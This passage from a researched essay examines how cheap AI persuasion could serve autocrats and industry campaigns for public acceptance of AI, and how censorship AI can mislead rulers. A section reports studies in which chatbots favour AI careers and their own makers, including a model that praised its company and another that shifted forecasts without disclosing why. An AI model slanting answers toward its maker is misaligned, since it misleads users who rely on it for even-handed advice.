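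At *k* = 64, a 70% majority is already too large for the rival to reverse. At *k* = 16 the leader has to raise support to 75% to make it safe, and at *k* = 6 to 91%. At *k* = 3 the rival could afford to reverse even unanimous support, so the leader gives up. Over a longer horizon, the leader would expect to return to power, so he would want a public he could win back cheaply. Kunievsky solved this version numerically and found that very cheap persuasion leads both rivals to split the public evenly. So as persuasion gets cheaper, polarisation may fall and then rise.

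Cheaper persuasion helps a leader with no rival, but it hurts one who must soon hand the same tool to an opponent. An autocrat may therefore gain much more from AI persuasion than a party that expects to lose an election eventually.

### How far to trust the model

The least realistic assumption is probably that opinion stays where the leader puts it. In the longest follow-up of AI conversations, only about 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months. If only 14% of a shift lasted until the next period, a leader with *k* = 16 and no rival would lower support by about one point instead of six, and his gain would fall from 0.09 to less than 0.01. Fading matters much less to a leader who wins a majority just before he needs it. So short campaigns for whatever the government wants at the moment seem more likely than a long effort to divide the country.

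Citizens in the model also never notice, resent or resist the persuasion, and no independent newspaper tells them about it. A real government caught undermining support for its own policy would at least be embarrassed, and people already think less of organisations that use chatbots for political outreach. Independent media could also push opinion back, which would raise the cost of shifting it.

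The argument depends on the leader knowing exactly how many people support a policy and what it would cost to change that. An autocrat whose subjects are afraid to speak may know neither. If he aims for 50% support and is wrong by three points, the majority may oppose him when he needs its support, so he would probably want a margin of safety. The cost formula is also questionable for AI, because editing an assistant's system prompt costs about the same whether it has one million users or ten million, which makes large shifts relatively cheap. But the last opponents of a policy are usually the hardest to convert, so the cost may still rise steeply when few are left.

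Real governments have more than two policies to choose from. They can often find a different majority for each issue, or win support on one issue by conceding on another, without changing anybody's mind.

The biggest problem is with the word "polarisation", which Kunievsky measures only by how close opinion is to an even split. By that measure, a country where half the people slightly prefer each policy and nobody cares much is completely polarised, while one where 10% of people hate the other 90% is fairly united. Kunievsky acknowledges that other researchers measure hostility between groups or the distance between parties instead. But the distinction affects his argument as well as the terminology, because his leader wants a public that is easy to sway. Committed partisans are hard to sway, as the small effects in the American presidential race suggest. The leader would do best with people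 who are evenly divided and mostly indifferent, which isn't much like what people usually mean when they worry about polarisation.

Cheap persuasion can also bring people's political views closer together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomised trials on representative American samples in which chatbots significantly reduced polarisation. This is compatible with Kunievsky's claim, which is about what leaders would choose to do with the technology.

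### Rulers who seem competent

An autocrat may care less about winning support for a particular policy than about keeping people from wanting to remove him. Guriev and Treisman (2015) built a theory around the second aim in *How Modern Dictators Survive*. In what they call an informational autocracy, the ruler survives mainly by convincing people that he governs well, and uses much less terror than earlier dictators did.

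In their model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite knows which, but the public has to infer it from living standards, state propaganda and anything the elite manages to publish. If people conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can pay for propaganda, censor the elite, buy its silence or equip the police, but spending on any of these lowers living standards, which people can see for themselves.

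In the model, propaganda works even though everyone knows the ruler has a reason to lie, because a competent ruler can make a convincing case for free, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake it and can't always afford to. If half of all rulers are competent, and an incompetent one manages a convincing message 40% of the time, someone who hears a convincing message should think it 71% likely that the ruler is competent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)).

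Cheaper propaganda helps an incompetent ruler at first, because he can send convincing messages more often. But if he can send one 80% of the time, people who receive the same message should put the chance that their ruler is competent at only 56%. If AI lets every ruler send one, people learn nothing from it and are back at 50%. They would then have to judge the ruler by their living standards and by whatever criticism gets past the censor. Guriev and Treisman assume that an incompetent ruler can't afford fully convincing propaganda, and AI might make that assumption false. Real people may also be slower than the model's citizens to discount what they hear.

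Cheaper propaganda also changes how a ruler handles the elite. When more people believe the official story, a critic who contradicts it has more effect, so the elite demands more money to stay silent. Guriev and Treisman conclude that the ruler becomes less likely to buy critics off and more likely to censor them. For some values in the model, either censorship or bribery can persist, and a ruler can get stuck with censorship even though paying for silence would give him a better chance of survival.

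### Whether propaganda replaces violence

This kind of ruler uses violence only as a last resort, partly because it suggests that he has failed. When an aide proposed death threats against a television magnate, Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of the Peruvian president Alberto Fujimori, had the magnate stripped of his citizenship instead. The magnate then lost control of his station under a rule against foreign ownership of the media.

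*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2018) presents data that fit this account. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 58% of those who took power in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for those who took power in the 1970s to 16% for those who took power in the 2000s. The real decline may be even larger, because better monitoring should have uncovered more abuses over time.

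These counts end in 2015, before LLM chatbots, so they can't show what AI does. The authors also think that rising education, pressure from human rights groups and the end of the Cold War contributed. A ruler can also go back to the old methods, as may have happened in Turkey, where the government detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt.

Other researchers think propaganda and repression go together, and Talgatova (2026) sets out this dispute in a review of research on information control. In *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* (Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin, 2025), harsher repression makes persuasion more effective. Someone who risks only a small fine might join a protest once she is 60% sure that the ruler is bad. If she risks ten years in prison, she may need to be 90% sure, and much weaker propaganda will keep her at home. A regime that removes its most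 sceptical citizens can also manipulate the rest more heavily.

*A Price Theory of Propaganda* gives another reason to expect coercion and propaganda together: coercion can force people to sit through propaganda they would otherwise avoid. In that model, politicians win support with patronage, public services and policy concessions, and propaganda lets them offer less of these. A ruler without competitors keeps all of this benefit, while rival politicians can free-ride on each other's messages in favour of the system as a whole. Persuasion is therefore worth more to a leader without rivals, as in Kunievsky's model.

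It is less clear that a ruler would gain from a chatbot that tells each citizen something different. In their 2023 paper *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Arda Gitmez and Konstantin Sonin found that when citizens choose whether to listen to individual sources, the dictator can't do better than sending everyone the same public message. This is a theoretical result, but it agrees with the experiments in which personalisation added little.

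### Evidence that could decide between the theories

The theories disagree about what should happen as persuasion becomes cheaper.

| Theory | Public opinion | Treatment of critics |
|---|---|---|
| Kunievsky, no rival | Support for policies moves towards 50% | Not in the model |
| Kunievsky, two rivals | Majorities may grow, then shrink towards 50% | Not in the model |
| Guriev and Treisman | More people think the ruler is competent, until they stop believing the message | More censorship, fewer payoffs, little violence while propaganda works |
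| Gitmez and colleagues | The regime persuades more heavily and gains from a less diverse public | More repression alongside more propaganda |

Gitmez and colleagues show that repression makes propaganda more useful. The last row adds the inference that cheaper propaganda should also lead to more repression, if the two are complements in the usual economic sense. In their model, propaganda works less well in a diverse society, so the regime can gain by making people more alike, whereas in Kunievsky's model a leader without a rival gains by dividing them.

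Kunievsky's most distinctive prediction is that a leader will sometimes weaken support for a policy he currently favours. Researchers could test this by polling people on the same policy questions for years and comparing the answers with the government's position at the time. An even split in opinion would be weak evidence on its own, since many things divide a country. Leaked instructions for a government's chatbot to raise doubts about the government's own policy would be much stronger evidence.

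Testing Guriev and Treisman's theory requires asking separately whether the ruler is competent, because approval could rise while opinions on tariffs stay the same. They have already found one sign of the gap they describe between the elite and everyone else. In the Gallup World Poll, highly educated people in authoritarian states were more critical of their government than other people there, while in democracies they were more likely to approve of it. If AI propaganda works mainly on the uninformed, this gap should widen in autocracies that adopt it. But people in those countries may be afraid to answer honestly, so pollsters would need a method that hides each person's answer even from the interviewer.

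Researchers could test whether propaganda replaces violence by comparing political killings and arrests before and after governments adopt AI persuasion, in countries where persuasion became cheaper for reasons unrelated to any threat to the ruler. Otherwise the comparison would be misleading, because a frightened ruler may increase propaganda and arrests at the same time whether or not one makes the other more useful. Suitable cases might exist if LLMs became fluent in some languages years before others, giving otherwise similar autocracies cheap propaganda at different times. Arrests should then fall first in the countries with early access if propaganda replaces repression, and rise there first if it makes repression more useful.

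## Campaigns to win public acceptance of AI

Leaders may want the public to accept AI itself. The argument that they will "engineer" this consent, in Bernays's phrase, has three premises: leaders gain when AI spreads, much of the public is wary of it, and changing people's minds costs less than giving them what they ask for. If all three hold, a leader who needs public cooperation will pay for persuasion before offering stricter rules or lower electricity bills.

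The first premise is probably true. Investors and executives own shares in companies that must sell much more AI to justify their value, and governments hope AI will bring growth and military strength. They all need some public cooperation because AI runs in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers that require land, permits and a lot of electricity. The University of Virginia researchers who run the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* call public opinion a critical resource because it can decide whether a project gets built.

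Polls support the second premise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. Of those surveyed, 39% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive effect, and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas of life where more people expected AI to help than to do harm.

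The third premise is harder to assess. TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* links to a report that the backlash against data centres cost tech firms $130 billion in three months. Even if the true cost was a hundredth of that, it would be about nine times what the largest pro-AI campaign network had raised by April 2026. But campaign spending is good value only if it wins public acceptance. Leaders also disagree about what the public should accept, so they spend some of their money opposing each other.

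### The industry's campaigns

The largest network is Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

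Super PACs have to name their donors, so outsiders can see how few they have. In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future itself raised $25 million, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. NOTUS (2026) also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among the super PAC's main donors in 2025.

Leading the Future (2025) says it aims to support candidates who want one national set of rules for AI. The industry would find a single federal law easier to comply with than 50 state laws, particularly if it was lenient. But one of the network's first candidate advertisements didn't mention AI directly. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that it presented Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, as a Trump conservative who would promote technology investment in the race to beat China.

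The advertisement uses fear of a rival to shift voters' attention from whether they want more AI to whether they want China to win. Even someone who dislikes AI may then respond as the sponsor hopes. The appeal isn't necessarily dishonest, since the two countries do compete over AI, but voters who saw the advertisement had little chance of learning that its sponsor cared mainly about AI regulation.

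Build American AI is Leading the Future's policy organisation. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign on political issues without disclosing its donors. Federal records show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, but the public can't tell who else has funded it.

The group says more than 500,000 people have signed up as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on online advertisements to recruit them, about a dollar per name. The advertisements asked people to leave their contact details to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home.

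Apparent grassroots support works because people judge what is reasonable by other people's opinions, and because politicians find it awkward to dismiss their constituents. The cryptocurrency industry used a similar list of supporters to present its demands as those of a "crypto voter" instead of a few executives. Most of Build American AI's supporters are probably real people, but typing an email address takes seconds, and nobody outside the group knows how many would do more.

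Some of them may also have misunderstood what they were supporting. One advertisement said that "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation. Transformer searched the group's website for mentions of regulation and found only one outside the privacy policy, in a template letter asking legislators to clear away unnecessary rules.

### Paid influencers and data-centre advertisements

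In the spring of 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that Build American AI was also paying social media influencers. The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised the report, describes two phases. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of them was Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers on Instagram. She labelled her post as an advertisement, but it didn't name Build American AI as the sponsor until it was edited.

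In the second phase, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. In a sample script, the speaker worried that China might get her children's personal data and take American jobs. WIRED's sources were an employee of one agency and several influencers who had received offers, so its report is good evidence of the offers but gives little indication of how many people accepted. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that some influencers declined because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China.

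Influencers are useful messengers because their followers trust them. People who have watched an influencer cook and raise children for years may believe a message from them that they would ignore from a venture capitalist. Hiding the sponsor protects this trust, because people usually discount a message once they know somebody paid for it. Similarly, chatbots seem to become less persuasive when people think they are politically biased.

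A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, suggests that such arrangements are fairly common. It identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share mostly pro-industry articles about AI. Only three of the articles urged caution. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship, though one was labeled an advertisement and named Build American AI.

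The investigation found that the posts' shortened links passed through a tracking address associated with Urban Legend, a company that pays influencers for clicks. This is convincing evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence about who hired it. The company declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies, so it has an interest in the story. Some of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which suggests that the industry wasn't working from a common plan.

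OpenAI told WIRED that it has no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and has given them no money or other support. Palantir, the data analysis company, also denied funding them. These denials are consistent with the records, which show that Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated as an individual. But a president can promote a company's interests without spending its money, so OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether the company benefits.

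At the end of August 2026, Build American AI turned to data centres with an advertising campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Bloomberg reported that the campaign would cost millions of dollars, according to *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026). The group told Bloomberg that driving investment away would deprive Americans of well-paid jobs, and that "the loudest and most extreme voices" shouldn't decide the country's future.

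The warning about jobs also appeals to fear, in this case of losing out. The remark about extreme voices could work differently, because most Americans already opposed having a data centre nearby. If they came to believe that only a few extremists agreed with them, some might keep their objections to themselves. Kuran's preference falsification would then make the project look popular without changing anyone's private opinion. Nobody has shown that the advertisements had this effect.

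### The campaign for stricter rules

People who want more AI regulation have also built a campaign network with money from the AI industry. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its affiliate Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

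The table combines these figures with the spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the November 2026 midterm elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | One national framework for AI | More government oversight of AI |
| Known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Brockman, Perplexity | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
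| Raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted stricter rules apparently spent more on the midterms, although its figure is self-reported. Other organisations joined it, including the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to oppose Leading the Future and similar groups. The Alliance spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, and both lost.

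These campaigns use some of the same techniques. Warnings about what AI could do to jobs, children or the human race appeal to fear, as warnings about China do. Public First Action has presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though Transformer pointed out that its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

This can therefore reasonably be called elite persuasion too. Anthropic could gain from rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't, and from a reputation for caution that attracts customers. Both networks spent heavily on other candidates in a New York congressional primary that Micah Lasher won. He told supporters he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company.

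Carson's side can reply that its donors are asking for rules that would bind Anthropic too. It also has less persuading to do, since about two-thirds of Americans already think the government regulates AI too little. Its campaign is therefore hardly engineering their consent, although it may be exploiting opinions they already hold.

Neither network wants the public to reject AI. Public First's donors include people who make their living from it, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Stricter rules might even make people more willing to accept AI, and conceding them would then achieve what the advertisements were meant to achieve. This possibility challenges the premise that leaders will always find it easier to persuade the public than to make concessions.

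### What governments tell the public

President Trump has promoted data centres on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that communities should reject them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". He promised jobs and far lower taxes to those that accepted them. The promise of lower taxes is at least doubtful, because numerous states have given data centres exemptions that cost billions in tax revenue, as TechRadar notes.

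His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that some of the opposition came from "foreign-sourced dark money" rather than from locals. According to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, wealthy investors have spread the more specific theory that China pays the activists, despite a lack of evidence. Like the argument that America must support data centres because China competes with it in AI, this theory uses fear of a rival, but it is more harmful because it gives people a reason to stop listening to their neighbours.

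Other governments promote AI less confrontationally. When the British government adopted its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it promised economic growth and gave concrete examples, such as cameras that spot potholes and public servants who spend less time on paperwork. This is still advocacy, and the government emphasized benefits over drawbacks, but it did so openly, and voters can check whether the promised improvements happen.

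American politicians haven't taken a common position. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, supported the expansion of data centres and then announced a statewide moratorium on new ones in August 2026. He seems to have followed public opinion rather than led it, as Bernays believed leaders often do.

### What the polls can show

Public opinion of AI has not improved, as it should have if these campaigns had won over the country. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. The share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

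Most of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, before Leading the Future existed. The figure went from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026, when the campaigns began in earnest. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the newer survey of 3,488 adults, so concern may not have changed.

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) compares surveys from January and August of that year. The Annenberg researchers also asked their own questions about data centres in early spring and again in summer.

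| Opinion | Earlier in 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 42% | 39% |
| Opposes a new data centre in the area (Annenberg) | 49% | 61% |
| Data centres are mostly bad for the environment (Pew) | 39% | 54% |
| Data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs (Pew) | 38% | 50% |
| Data centres are mostly bad for the quality of life nearby (Pew) | 30% | 49% |

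The three-point fall in the first row is too small to distinguish from chance. The other changes are much larger than sampling error, and Pew found them in both parties. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 31% to 47%, even though their president vocally supported the centres.

Different pollsters' figures are hard to compare. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found seven in ten people opposed in March, when the Annenberg researchers found 49%. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and a quarter did so in the summer survey, while nearly everyone in Gallup's survey took a side. The rise in opposition across Annenberg's surveys is therefore more informative than the gap between the two pollsters. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers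 Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) also found growing opposition among registered voters.

One popular explanation is that people oppose data centres because they are angry about AI in general. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) supports this with a poll from Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, in which only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data centre. But if anger about AI explained the change, general opinion of AI should have worsened too, and the Annenberg researchers found no such change. People who were already angry about AI may have directed that anger at data centres, or people may simply have been worried about their electricity bills.

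None of this shows what opinion would have been without the campaigns. Annenberg would have recorded a 12-point rise in opposition if news about bills and noise had added 15 points and advertisements had taken away three. It would have recorded the same rise if the news had added 12 points and the advertisements had done nothing, or if the news had added ten points and annoyance at the advertisements had added two.

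Both surveys also finished before Build American AI began its data-centre advertisements at the end of August, so they can't measure the effect of those advertisements. Comparing Ohio with other states afterwards wouldn't reveal much about it either, because the group chose states where it expected a fight. A good test would show the advertisements in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then poll both. The sponsors could do this fairly cheaply, but they would have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

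### What the election results can show

NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future's candidates for Congress won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled at the time. The difference is very weak evidence of which network persuaded more voters, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats and most of its candidates would have won without its spending.

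Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) describes three Republicans who won early primaries in safe seats, including a Texas candidate who had both Trump's endorsement and $500,000 of the network's spending. Her victory doesn't show whether the money made any difference. According to an article republished by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by then had won their primaries and one had lost.

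The network did worse in competitive races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relays reports that most of its candidates in these races lost in November, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Trump had won that state by 18 points in 2024, and groups linked to the network spent over $4 million on her. But her defeat isn't evidence that the money was useless, because it came in a Democratic landslide.

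The primary in New York's 12th district came closest to a direct contest between the two sides. Groups that favoured regulation spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI regulation law, Rogelberg reports, while Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Lasher, which suggests that spending on AI did not decide the race. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. After winning, Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

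It isn't clear how much voters cared about AI. Rogelberg cites polling from before the primary in which AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites a November exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. Interest probably grew between the two polls, but people also tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly, and it is much harder for an issue to rank highly against 38 others.

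In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes says the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where her party needed it to. Her judgment as a strategist, made after a heavy defeat, agrees with the polls, but neither is a test of the message itself.

Leading the Future may not need to persuade voters. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians about what will happen to them if they regulate AI without the industry's input. An $8 million campaign against one state legislator could frighten hundreds of others, whether or not it changed the result. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

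If this is the real strategy, the industry is trying to get its way without the public's consent rather than trying to engineer that consent. The strategy also has limits. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Conway said he wouldn't donate again.

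### Whether using AI makes people accept it

The most effective way to promote AI might be to get people to use it. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI made no separate difference.

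Using AI may make people more optimistic about it, but optimistic people may also be more willing to use it. A survey can't easily separate these effects, but an experiment could do so by giving randomly chosen non-users a free assistant for several months and comparing their opinions with those of non-users who had to wait for theirs.

Even if using AI improves people's opinion of it, the effect has limits. Heavy users opposed a local data centre almost as often as non-users did (60% versus 64%).

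### Chatbots that favour AI or their makers

Almost everything described so far was a campaign about AI that people ran with money, advertisements and influencers. A campaign by AI would use chatbots or AI-written text to make people view AI more favourably. Chatbots can change opinions on other policies when researchers instruct them to, but there is much less evidence that anyone uses them this way to promote AI.

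Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether 11 models generally favor AI when giving advice. They asked the models 100 open-ended questions about what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the models' lists of five recommendations, and when it did, it was usually first. This doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how often good advice would include AI, and it may well belong near the top of the list for someone starting a company in 2026.

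The researchers next tested the models' salary estimates, which they could check against real salaries. Using American job records, they matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, industry and state. On average, the models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0% and for the others by 3.5%. When the researchers changed only the job title to one related to AI, the estimates rose by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. A student who relied on such estimates might choose a degree in AI expecting a higher salary than the jobs pay.

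Models might also favour the company that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and scored how favourably each model discussed them. The plan was published before the experiment, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results afterwards. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed stories about their own makers more favourably than stories about other companies. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of this.

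A user showed Grok an article about its tendency to consult Elon Musk's posts and asked whether to change how he dealt with xAI. Grok replied that no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency. This was one of the more extreme answers, and the average effect was far milder. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism on every story). A usable chatbot could hardly get near 1, so 0.15 isn't trivial, but most users would never notice favouritism of that size in a single conversation.

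Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, studied the same problem using questions that weren't directly about the company. They had users mention a possible investment in a particular firm and ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude gave a lower probability when the firm was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and it mostly didn't say that the choice of firm had affected its answer. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

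The two studies found conflicting results for OpenAI, but they measured different things. A model could be lenient toward its maker when discussing a scandal and still give an even-handed forecast. In one of two datasets, OpenAI's coding agent also gave higher scores to text labelled as from an OpenAI model. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, since they developed most of their tests on Claude, and many of the effects were small.

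None of these researchers measured whether the bias changes users' opinions of AI, and they couldn't tell from the answers alone whether a company intended it. A model trained on millions of enthusiastic articles about AI careers would recommend those careers even if nobody at the company wanted it to. The instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk shows that deliberate bias is possible, but that instruction protected a person's reputation and wasn't an attempt to win acceptance for AI.

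Limited evidence suggests that AI writes some of the material for campaigns about AI. Model Republic found that Urban Legend's influencers promoted unsigned policy editorials from Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026. It also found that, in a check, Lyceum's other editorials were rated largely AI-generated. That rating doesn't apply to the promoted editorials, and AI-writing detectors make mistakes. Even if AI wrote all of the editorials, paid people still promoted them to readers.

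### When promoting AI becomes manipulation

Defenders of these campaigns can say that informing people about a useful technology is legitimate. People do have reason to hear about it. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, and a patient who refused a better diagnosis because of a vague fear of AI would be worse off. Data centre operators say worries about their water use are overblown but admit that the concern about electricity is warranted. For comparison, a Caltech survey described other uses of the same amounts of water and electricity. Changing people's minds with an accurate comparison like that is not manipulation.

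A campaign also isn't manipulative just because its sponsor is rich or stands to profit. Companies advertise cars for profit, and a rule against campaigning by interested parties would silence both Anthropic and the opponents of data centres. Appeals to fear aren't always manipulative either, since fear is a reasonable response to a real danger that is described accurately.

A campaign is manipulative if it deceives people or gets around their judgment. Build American AI's data-centre advertisements were mostly ordinary persuasion, unless their promises of jobs were false. Calling half a million names "grassroots" support without mentioning the advertisements that produced them was misleading, though not an outright lie. The undisclosed influencer posts are the clearest case of manipulation, because they worked by letting followers mistake a paid message for a friend's opinion. Burgum's claim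 about foreign money would also be manipulation if he knew he had no evidence for it.

Disclosure would easily fix some of this. If an influencer says at the start of her video that Build American AI is paying her $5,000, the video is an ordinary advertisement, and her followers can decide how seriously to take it. A chatbot's slight bias toward its maker is harder to fix, because the company may not know about the bias and so can't disclose it.

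## How surveillance and censorship AI can mislead rulers

A leader who wants to shape public opinion has to know what it is. The first way AI could harm its controllers is by misleading a ruler about what his people think. Even without AI, frightened people hide their views from him, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. AI might help him discover those views, but it might also turn people's silence into scores and charts that look more reliable than they are.

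Rulers use AI to delete posts, identify likely opponents and track the public mood. Some mistakes in these tasks do much more damage than others. A joke that a censorship system misses reaches a few thousand people, but a ruler who misreads the public mood may raise fuel prices when people are already unhappy.

### Learning from people who censor themselves

Developers train a censorship model on posts labelled as sensitive or harmless until it can classify new ones. It usually handles new wording better if the training examples were varied.

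Self-censorship removes many of the sensitive examples from a model's training data. For example, angry customers of a failing bank might have 20 equally common ways of complaining, but dare to post only three of them. A model that had memorised only those three would catch every complaint in normal times, but just 15% of them if a crisis made people bold enough to use all 20. Another million posts from the quiet period wouldn't help, because they would contain the same three complaints.

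Real models do better than this because they can recognise similar wording. Eddie Yang ran an experiment with Weibo posts to test whether the problem remains. The latest version of the study is *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which the *American Journal of Political Science* has accepted, according to Purdue University, where Yang now works.

Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes how the 2023 version worked. Yang collected ten million posts from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, and treated them as a sample of what people say when they aren't afraid. He used a real company's censorship model to identify which posts would count as sensitive. He then varied how much simulated users censored themselves or falsified their views, and measured how accurately AI trained on the resulting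 data could censor.

Accuracy fell as repression increased, and most of all in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views. Yang's abstract doesn't say how large these drops were, so it supports the claim that repression makes AI censors worse, but not that it makes them useless.

Some users were probably already holding back when they wrote the early pandemic posts, which would make the true loss of information larger than the experiment suggests. But censors in a real crisis could label the new posts and retrain their model within days, which would shorten the period when it works badly.

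Censorship accuracy is only indirect evidence of how well a ruler understands his people. The posts people don't write would also distort a summary of public opinion, but a ruler has other sources. Farrell mentions that authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials see, and set up petition systems. One reader of his essay objected that China's rulers have held power since 1949 using informants and local officials' reports, and could presumably continue to do so. That is a good reason to doubt that a bad AI system would bring down a government by itself. The danger is greater if the government trusts the AI enough to neglect its other sources.

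A government can also leave some criticism uncensored. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China largely solves the problem this way, by letting the internet inform the central government while stopping people from using it to organise protests. This probably works well for complaints about potholes or a corrupt mayor, but less well for opinions about the national leadership, which people have more reason to keep to themselves.

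### Data from freer countries

Yang also tried adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, which China's censors don't control. These posts contained some of the angry language missing from Weibo, and the model became significantly more accurate. But Pluralistic reports that it was still far less accurate than a model trained on a full set of uncensored posts.

Free speech abroad can therefore make censorship at home more effective. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) points out that authoritarian governments have little subversive text of their own but can collect it from democracies. Another of Farrell's readers compared this to an old joke in which communism conquers the world, but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to learn what things should cost.

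*China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law's (2026) essay for the Carnegie Endowment, explains why foreign data help only partly. Chinese users avoid censors with puns, words that sound alike and cultural references, which may look nothing like political posts on Western platforms. Foreign workers would often miss this language too, so it is difficult to use them to label or write examples. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese people to write plainly on Western platforms so that the censors can't collect more coded language there.

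His opening example shows the system's strengths and limits. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the conversation rose sharply on Chinese platforms, and then the censors suppressed it. One user sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, a messaging app, but the colleague never received it. Nobody could have trained a model for that conversation in advance, but the censors only had to learn which words to block.

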